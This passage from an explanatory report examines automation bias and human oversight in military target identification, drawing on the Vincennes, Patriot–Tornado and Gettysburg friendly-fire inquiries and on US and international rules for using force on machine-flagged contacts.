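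Asking operators for their own answer before showing the machine's reduces over-reliance, but it could also make them defend that answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite a concern that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out an answer themselves. Scores on their own puzzles did not suffer, so any increase in algorithm aversion was small or offset by better use of the advice. When a contact may attack within a minute, the delay is the more obvious drawback.

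Training may affect automation bias and algorithm aversion separately. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the West Point results that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. But their comparison of cadets with civilians can't establish that training caused the cadets' lower automation bias, and their measure of aversion is too broad to rule out an effect of training on it. A better test would randomly assign cadets to take a course or not, then count separately how often each group accepts a correction it needs and how often it accepts one that makes a right answer wrong.

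The two errors should also be weighted differently. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of algorithm aversion in which rejecting the machine's answer may have led to 290 deaths. But rejection can also be reasonable. In the example above, the machine is right in 190 of 230 disagreements, or 83%. Suppose it labels a contact hostile and the operator thinks the contact is an airliner. Even if the 83% figure holds for this kind of contact, it is well below the 99% threshold used earlier for force. The operator should hold fire and look again, but an experiment that scores only the answers would record this as algorithm aversion whenever the machine was right.

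## Investigations of misidentified aircraft

Official inquiries show how crews use machine output when their lives depend on the classification, which the experiments above could not test. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreporting altitude data that their system had measured correctly. In 2003 the crew of a US Patriot missile battery accepted their computer's wrong classification and shot down a British jet. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet while the ship's identification equipment was faulty.

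| | Vincennes | Patriot battery | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real aircraft | Airbus A300 airliner | Tornado jet | F/A-18F jet |
| Crew's belief | F-14 fighter | Anti-radiation missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About one minute | Not in the Navy's summary |
| Machine output | Correct altitude, but a misleading transponder reply | Wrong classification | Faulty identification equipment |
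| Possible check | Altitude readout on the console | Waiting, or asking other units | Asking other units |
| Deaths | 290 | 2 | None |

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, computers, displays and missiles, recorded the flight on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times in the table are GMT, and distances are in nautical miles.

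| Time | Recorded data | Crew's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a transponder code linked to F-14s, and another tags the aircraft "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner |
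| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and the crew keep sending warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | An operator starts to report falling altitude |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner sent only a Mode III transponder code, which both civil and military aircraft use. But an operator saw a military Mode II code on a separate display, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the area being queried stayed over the airport because an operator had to move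 it by hand. Layers of air that day could carry a signal unusually far. When another operator queried the airliner again, only the Mode III code came back.

The mistake about altitude came later. The captain's large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on the operators' consoles. Fogarty suggested that the operator reporting a descent had mixed up range and altitude, or had called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The captain's main air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

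The captain, Will Rogers, had in effect taken a second look by waiting while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 12, which gained him more than a minute. But the new information came from an operator who already believed that the aircraft was an F-14, so its errors were not independent of the first mistake. Three others also reported that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

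Other evidence was accurate but weak. The aircraft did not answer warnings, but Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The aircraft was heading almost straight for the ship, but so would most airliners on the air route to Dubai, because the ship was one mile from the route's centreline.

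The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also tracked the aircraft. Its captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass and partly because he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Neither reason required him to decide that it was an airliner. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian pilgrimage flight and telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing this. The Sides is a useful but imperfect comparison, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the ship was not firing at gunboats.

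Fogarty found no negligence. He attributed the crew's errors to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data, and wrote that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle. He recommended that the navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens, and find a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Defence secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined, and Central Command, which ran US operations in the region, was told in a memo with the US Department of Defense report to withdraw an administrative censure.

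### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. This account goes back to 1988, when Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that sailors had misread the radar data and that investigators blamed them rather than the machine. But Aegis could have supplied correct data without identifying the aircraft.

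Fogarty's report contradicts the claim. Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and recorded the right transponder code. These readings were consistent with an airliner, but a fighter can also climb and send a Mode III code. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crowe wrote that the navy had "never advertised" Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to judge this themselves.

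The operator on the Vincennes entered "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders required it for every aircraft coming from Iran, and another crew member added "F-14". The crew relied on one transponder code without checking which aircraft had sent it, which resembles automation bias. This was not algorithm aversion, because the crew had no machine identification to reject.

The claim is partly true. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the system. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

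Crowe disagreed, arguing that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy that was approaching and not answering, and the crew would probably have done the same. If Crowe was right, the default label mattered more than the two mistakes, and correcting the mistakes would not have been enough. Crist said he would have the order behind the default label corrected.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

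*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) describes how a Patriot crew accepted their computer's mistaken classification of a British jet and shot it down. Late on 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a transponder query, got no reply, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard.

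The criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are dangerous where friendly aircraft are common and enemy missiles are rare. If the criteria wrongly match one friendly flight in 5,000, and 20,000 friendly flights pass the batteries, the crews will see four false missile symbols. If the enemy fires one missile in that time and the computer recognises it, only one symbol in five will be correct. That is below even the 50% threshold that applies when a miss and a mistaken attack are equally bad.

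The lack of a transponder reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so it was not independent confirmation. The crew may have treated it as a separate reason to fire.

The Tornado should have answered the battery's encrypted query. Ground crew had tested its transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had also failed to load the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The board considered this a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

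If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. Checking with other units would have been safer, but some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

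The crew were less likely to question the symbol because the army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused their training on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board nevertheless found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, including those rules, the classification criteria, the training and the routes planners had given returning aircraft.

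British and American officials emphasised different causes. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. The US inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The transponder failure explains why the Tornado sent no identification signal, but not why the computer's criteria allowed it to classify a jet without that signal as a missile.

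### The Gettysburg and its own side's jets

The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ships had arrived about a week earlier, and their strike group had just carried out its first strike on Houthi positions in Yemen, according to Janes. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, since Fortune (2024) reported that US warships and aircraft had earlier shot down several Houthi drones and an anti-ship cruise missile.

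The crew could then see less because the ship limited its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. As the jets were returning to the carrier, a new shift took over in the ship's combat centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning.

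Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the crew of the Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18F flying as a refuelling tanker in the Red Sea, having identified it as a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's pilot thought the ship was aiming at a drone or missile until the weapon turned towards the jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders recognised the danger too late for it to help, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

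Task & Purpose reports that the faults affected two systems for recognising friendly aircraft: the IFF equipment and the Precise Participant Location and Identification system, through which friendly units share their positions. Defense-Aerospace adds that the operators did not clearly understand which identification functions were working and relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

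If the equipment that queries aircraft has a fault the crew don't know about, they can mistake silence for strong evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose a contact has a 10% chance of being hostile before the crew query it, and hostile contacts never reply. If the equipment normally gets replies from 98% of friendly aircraft, silence raises the chance that the contact is hostile to 85%. But if a fault lets only 10% of friendly replies through, silence raises it only to 11%, and a crew unaware of the fault will still treat it as 85%.

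The Gettysburg made the mistake despite being the first ship of its class to complete a modernisation programme that included major upgrades to its air defences, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. A crew has to know which parts of an upgraded system work and practise using them with other ships and aircraft.

The Navy's published findings mostly concern training and teamwork. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The other ships and aircraft could have provided another check, since they were linked to the Gettysburg by radio and shared radar data.

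The case shows the danger of relying on faulty equipment, but it is unclear from the Navy's summary whether a computer first labelled the jet a missile and the crew accepted the error, or the crew misclassified the jet themselves.

### Misread data and wrong classifications

Telling crews to trust the machine more might have helped on the Vincennes, where the altitude readout was right, but it would not have helped the Patriot crew, who had been trained to trust a system that was wrong. Telling crews to be more sceptical, like the warnings about automation bias in the previous section, might have helped the Patriot crew but not the crew of the Vincennes.

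Separating measurements from conclusions clarifies what each crew needed to check. Altitude is a measurement, while "anti-radiation missile" is a conclusion that the Patriot computer reached by applying a set of criteria to several measurements. On the Vincennes, checking the altitude would have taken seconds and shown that the reported descent was false. The Patriot crew could also have checked the Tornado's measured path, but that path did fit the criteria, so they needed information from outside their system, such as another unit's knowledge of returning aircraft.

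The two failures therefore call for different remedies. Showing "climbing" or "descending" beside an aircraft on the large screens, as Crowe suggested, makes a correct measurement harder to misreport but does not fix criteria that are too broad. Narrower criteria and better communications would have addressed the Patriot's problem, but they would not stop an operator from misreading a number.

Faster classification would not have given either crew much more time. Aegis detected the airliner almost as soon as it took off, but the airport was only 47 miles away and the airliner was approaching at about six miles a minute. Crowe wrote that geography limited the captain's decision time and that the machine could not lengthen it. Fogarty warned that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". The Vincennes crew had already tagged the aircraft as an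 F-14 about four minutes before they fired, so the most valuable time saving would have been a faster check of that label.

### What accident inquiries cannot measure

The systems in these cases used radar tracks, transponder replies and human-written rules, not modern machine learning. This made the Patriot's mistake easier to explain, because investigators could see that its criteria were too broad. A trained network has no written list of criteria, so to explain a similar mistake, investigators would need the exact input, the version of the network and tests to find out which features led to the label. Problems with displays, training and communications could occur with either kind of system.

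These inquiries also give no error rate. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf's airspace in 1988, but Fogarty's report does not establish how many of them US crews seriously considered firing at, so the share of those decisions that ended in a mistaken shootdown cannot be calculated from it. His exhibits include an analysis of a month of warnings to aircraft, which is the kind of record needed to start estimating an error rate. An estimate would also require knowing how often crews correctly recognised real attackers.

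Studying only mistaken shootdowns hides the danger of waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, and Fogarty lists that attack among the influences on Rogers. A rule that makes crews wait longer would prevent some mistaken shootdowns but could allow more attacks like the one on the Stark. Successful decisions also get less attention. The day before the Vincennes fired, the USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14, but the report mentions that encounter only as background.

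Testimony after an accident can be wrong even when witnesses are sincere. Several of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet before or during the engagement. The tapes show that it passed that altitude about 33 seconds after the missile hit, while it was falling. Without the tapes, investigators might have accepted the crew's version. The ship's report put the airliner at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe's first public account also had the aircraft diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles an hour.

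Even with good recordings, hindsight makes the right check look obvious. Anyone who knows that the aircraft was an airliner will notice the rising altitudes in the timeline above. The crew saw them among other numbers while a gun was jammed, the ship was turning sharply at 30 knots and books were falling from the desks. Fogarty listed 16 reasons behind the captain's decision, only some of which were false. A fairer test would mix the recordings with others from real attacks, replay them to crews who did not know the outcomes, and count both the airliners they fired at and the attackers they let through.

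## Rules and procedures for acting on a flag

A machine's flag is enough to justify storing an image or pointing another sensor at a ship. Using force requires much stronger evidence, and military rules describe that standard in phrases such as "reasonable certainty" rather than as a probability. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve every shot. In June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to update the policy.

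### A ladder of responses

An operator who receives a flag can choose among several responses, each of which costs more than the last if the flag is wrong.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Store the detection | Disk space | The flag |
| Point another sensor at the contact | Sensor time that other contacts lose | The flag, if it ranks above competing ones |
| Report the contact | Other units may act on an error | An analyst's check, or a label saying there was none |
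| Send a patrol | Fuel, and less cover elsewhere | A probability above the patrol threshold |
| Warn or board | Delay for a lawful crew, or a confrontation | For boarding, legal grounds |
| Use force | Deaths | Positive identification, a hostile act or hostile intent |

The standards for boarding and force come from law and military rules. The rest of the table uses the decision threshold derived earlier, since an agency needs no legal grounds to photograph a ship from orbit or to send a patrol boat through waters where the boat is already allowed to sail. An operator can also skip steps. For example, a crew facing a possible missile has no patrol to send and must decide using its own sensors and any reports other units send by radio.

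Reporting a weak flag can make it look like a confirmed one. In the earlier example, a flagged vessel had a 15% chance of being of interest, and an analyst's independent confirmation raised this to 76%. Suppose the software also sends its flag to a patrol headquarters as a written report. An officer there who sees the flag on one screen and the report on another may mistake the report for an analyst's confirmation and put the chance at 76%, although nobody has looked at the image.

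The US geospatial agency, NGA, faces this problem because it now releases some intelligence without human handling. Whitworth, its director at the time, said in June 2025 that it had begun sending out such products in a standard template. With a "machine-generated" label, the officer in the example would know not to count the report as a second opinion. To judge how far to trust the report, the officer would also need to know which image and model it came from, and how often that model is wrong on similar images.

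US intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203 equates "likely" with 55–80%, "very likely" with 80–95% and "almost certain" with 95–99%. Translating a classifier's score of 0.87 into "very likely" is correct only if the score is calibrated for the waters where the ship was seen. The scale also doesn't set the probability required for each action.

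### Confirming a suspicious fishing vessel

The opening example was a 40-metre fishing vessel working at night without AIS. Before sending a boat, a fisheries officer can compare the vessel's satellite position with the list of licensed vessels and with data from the separate satellite trackers that many countries require licensed boats to carry. If a licensed boat was at that position, the officer may have nothing left to investigate. Otherwise, the officer next needs a newer position.

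By the time the Sentinel-1 result arrives, the vessel could be anywhere within 50 nautical miles of its old position, a circle of about 7,900 square nautical miles. A patrol boat that travels at 20 knots and can see 10 nautical miles to either side would need about 20 hours to search the circle, while the vessel kept moving. An aircraft flying at 200 knots with a radar that covers a strip 40 nautical miles wide would need about one hour. If an aircraft is available, the agency can use it to find and photograph the vessel, and send the boat only if the photographs show a reason to board.

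The grounds for boarding a vessel depend on where it is. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may board and inspect foreign fishing vessels within its exclusive economic zone (up to 200 nautical miles from shore) to enforce its fishing laws. On the high seas, a warship generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a ship has no nationality or is engaged in one of a short list of offences, such as piracy. Neither illegal fishing nor a missing AIS signal is on the list, so boarding a foreign vessel there for those reasons usually requires an agreement with the country where it is registered.

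A satellite flag alone does not entitle a state to chase a ship either. The convention lets a state pursue a ship out of its waters only if it has good reason to believe that the ship broke its laws, and only after giving a signal to stop from a distance at which the crew can see or hear it. If a warship boards a foreign vessel on the high seas on a suspicion that proves unfounded, the vessel is owed compensation, provided it did nothing to justify the suspicion. Compensation makes the agency bear some of a false alarm's cost to the vessel, which it might otherwise ignore when setting its threshold.

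### What commanders must establish before using force

The US standing rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, allow force in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or anyone they are protecting. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Commanders can also declare an enemy's forces hostile, and their units may then attack those forces without waiting for either.

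In that last case, the attack depends on what the target is, so the crew needs positive identification. The card that US troops carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined positive identification as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target.

Classifiers are most useful for positive identification, because they help establish what a contact is but provide much less evidence of what it will do. Even if the "F-14" label had been correct, it would not have shown that the aircraft approaching the Vincennes was about to attack. A patrol aircraft and an attacking one can be the same type, so a crew acting in self-defence needs evidence of behaviour as well as a label.

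The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose methods that minimise harm to civilians and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

Most of these rules protect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, the treaty requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths and otherwise leaves existing naval and air law in place. Legal and naval experts restated much of that law in the San Remo Manual of 1994, which is influential but not binding. The manual also calls for all feasible measures to find out whether a target is military.

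The manual exempts airliners, small coastal fishing boats and ships carrying only civilian passengers from attack, as long as they do nothing to lose that protection. If attackers are unsure whether an exempt vessel or aircraft is helping the enemy's military action, they must presume that it isn't. A default such as the Vincennes' "unknown, assumed enemy" may be sensible for deciding which contacts to watch, but it reverses this presumption if a crew also uses it to decide whether to fire.

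Ordinary merchant ships are also protected, but they become lawful targets if, for example, they lay mines for the enemy, or are suspected of breaching a blockade and clearly refuse to stop after a warning. Correctly classifying a ship as a tanker is therefore not enough to determine whether a navy may attack it.

Civil aircraft have further protection under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Governments amended it after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and it now requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment preserves the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, so it doesn't settle what a crew should do about an aircraft it cannot identify.

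### Should the rules set a probability?

None of these rules states its standard as a percentage, and neither does the current US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not specify those thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean never firing. This is the same trade-off as in the threshold formula, but the directive assigns no values to the harm from a mistaken attack or a failed mission.

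Stating the required certainty as a number would give everyone the same standard. If one officer takes "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another takes it to mean 95%, they will treat the same contact differently without knowing it. Testers could also check a system against a number, whereas they cannot design a test for "reasonable". To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 independent decisions in a row without a mistake, which is demanding but possible.

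The probability that a contact is hostile doesn't alone determine whether an attack is justified, so no single threshold suits every case. Suppose two contacts each have a 95% chance of being hostile. One is a slow boat that a drone could photograph within two minutes at no risk, and the other may be a missile 40 seconds away. Attacking the boat without photographing it would breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, while waiting for more evidence about the possible missile could let it sink the ship.

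The crew would also have to estimate the probability that a contact is an enemy. A classifier's score may be badly calibrated, and the base rate of enemies among the contacts is usually a guess, so a rule requiring 99% certainty might only lead crews to write "99%" in the log whether or not they could support it. At 1,000 strikes a day, that standard would also allow ten mistaken ones, and an officer who had met it might see no reason to make one more call.

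The case for numerical thresholds is stronger for approving equipment than for individual decisions. A navy could require a classifier to label fewer than one airliner in 10,000 as a fighter before any ship uses it, and still leave crews to judge each contact. That rule would not depend on the base rate, because it concerns only the classifier's false-positive rate. The classifier would still need to be tested in conditions like those in which crews will use it.

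### What the US directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets. Software that identifies contacts, alerts an operator to them and controls when the weapon fires still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator makes that selection.

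Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that the targets are equipment and an operator can stop the firing. A ship's crew can therefore let its defences fire at incoming missiles without approving each shot.

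A particular flotilla or flight of aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a model of aircraft does not. An operator can select three boats on the screen and leave a semi-autonomous weapon to attack them. If the operator instead sets the weapon to attack any boat of that class, the weapon is autonomous because it selects the targets itself, and the classifier's errors directly affect what it hits.

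The directive also addresses domain shift, although it doesn't use the term. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, environment or intended targets change substantially, and weapon developers must monitor for changes that call for more testing. But software that only flags targets for people never needs the senior review, even when it moves from desert to jungle. Maven's accuracy fell sharply after this kind of move.

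The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so how far it covers targeting software depends on whether that software counts as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend testing and review to the stage where a wrong label first enters the chain, but it would also slow the updates the software needs when conditions change.

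The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers of the directive, including the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

### Changes to US policy in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. The deadline was 3 September, so an update may already have changed some of the provisions above. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping commanders accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system could meet that standard without anyone approving its actions in advance.

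The order also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security. If the armed forces adopt them, government buyers may finally be able to compare error rates between systems. But the methods may be classified, in which case people outside government would learn little.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect US and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Members of the House Armed Services Committee instead want to extend the directive to mission planning through their draft defence bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that proposes targets would then be subject to rules even if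 it never controls a weapon.

The Pentagon also approved a revision of US targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

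Whether an operator must approve each shot or only monitor the machine matters when time is short. Suppose a machine labels eight contacts hostile and the operator can check only five before the deadline. A machine that needs approval holds fire on the other three, so any real attacker among them gets through, while a machine that is only monitored fires at all three, even if one is an airliner. The operator checks five contacts in both cases, but the rule determines what happens to the unchecked ones, as it did in the referral experiment.

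Drones are a simpler case because nobody is aboard. A December 2025 Pentagon memo replaced about ten older ones and gave commanders discretion to defend the airspace over military sites in the United States against "all manner" of drone threats, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. A mistaken shot at a drone usually does far less harm than one at a crewed aircraft, which justifies a lower threshold for firing. But a crew may apply that threshold to a light aircraft that the software has mislabelled as a drone.

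The number of uncrewed systems is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for these systems to begin operating by October 2027.

Some projects already depart from existing guidance. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The projects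 surveyed are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, the armed forces could miss a fall in accuracy until it caused an accident.

### Whether human approval is a real check

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states that a person makes the final decision to strike after AI has found a target. The rule doesn't specify what that person must look at or for how long. A drone that steers itself to a target its pilot has picked would still comply.

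People who defend human approval argue that it keeps both judgement and responsibility with someone who can answer for them. The duty to verify a target falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack, who, unlike a neural network, can be tried in court. A person may also know things the classifier was not given, such as that a ferry is running late or that a neighbouring unit has jets returning. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger who fought in Afghanistan, makes the case for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*. As the title implies, his case does not depend on people being infallible.

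Critics reply that the approval becomes a formality when decisions must be made quickly. Speakers at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If that happens, the approving officer takes the blame for a label they had no time to check. The approval might even make matters worse if commanders trust a target list more because a person has signed it.

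The best-known figure for review time is for flagged people on land, not ships or aircraft. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that Israeli intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying its systems are only tools for analysts, who must verify targets independently.

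The time allowed for a review matters less than what the reviewer can check. Twenty seconds is too short to find out whether a tanker has lost its protection, but a reviewer who sees only the machine's label and score can't do much more in ten minutes. The directive requires weapon systems to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, and no review is useful without this.

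For stationary targets, hurried approval is mostly a staffing choice. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Even 5,000 a day would need only about 104 people, far fewer than the 2,000 whom Maven is said to replace. An armed force that can plan thousands of strikes a day can assign someone to examine each target, if commanders accept a delay of some minutes.

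More staff would not help a crew with a missile 40 seconds away. In such cases, the important human decisions come earlier, when officers choose the classification criteria, decide which areas the system may defend and switch on its automatic mode. The Patriot crew had about a minute to act on a symbol, but the people who set the battery's overly broad criteria could have taken months. Reviewing such systems' settings before a mission would prevent more mistakes than asking an operator to confirm each shot.

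An armed force can also plant wrong labels in an exercise, as suggested earlier for finding over-reliant operators, to measure whether its reviewers are really checking. A low rejection rate isn't enough to show this, because reviewers who approve 999 targets in 1,000 may have an excellent machine or may not be looking. The test would work only if the screen showed enough evidence to expose the errors.
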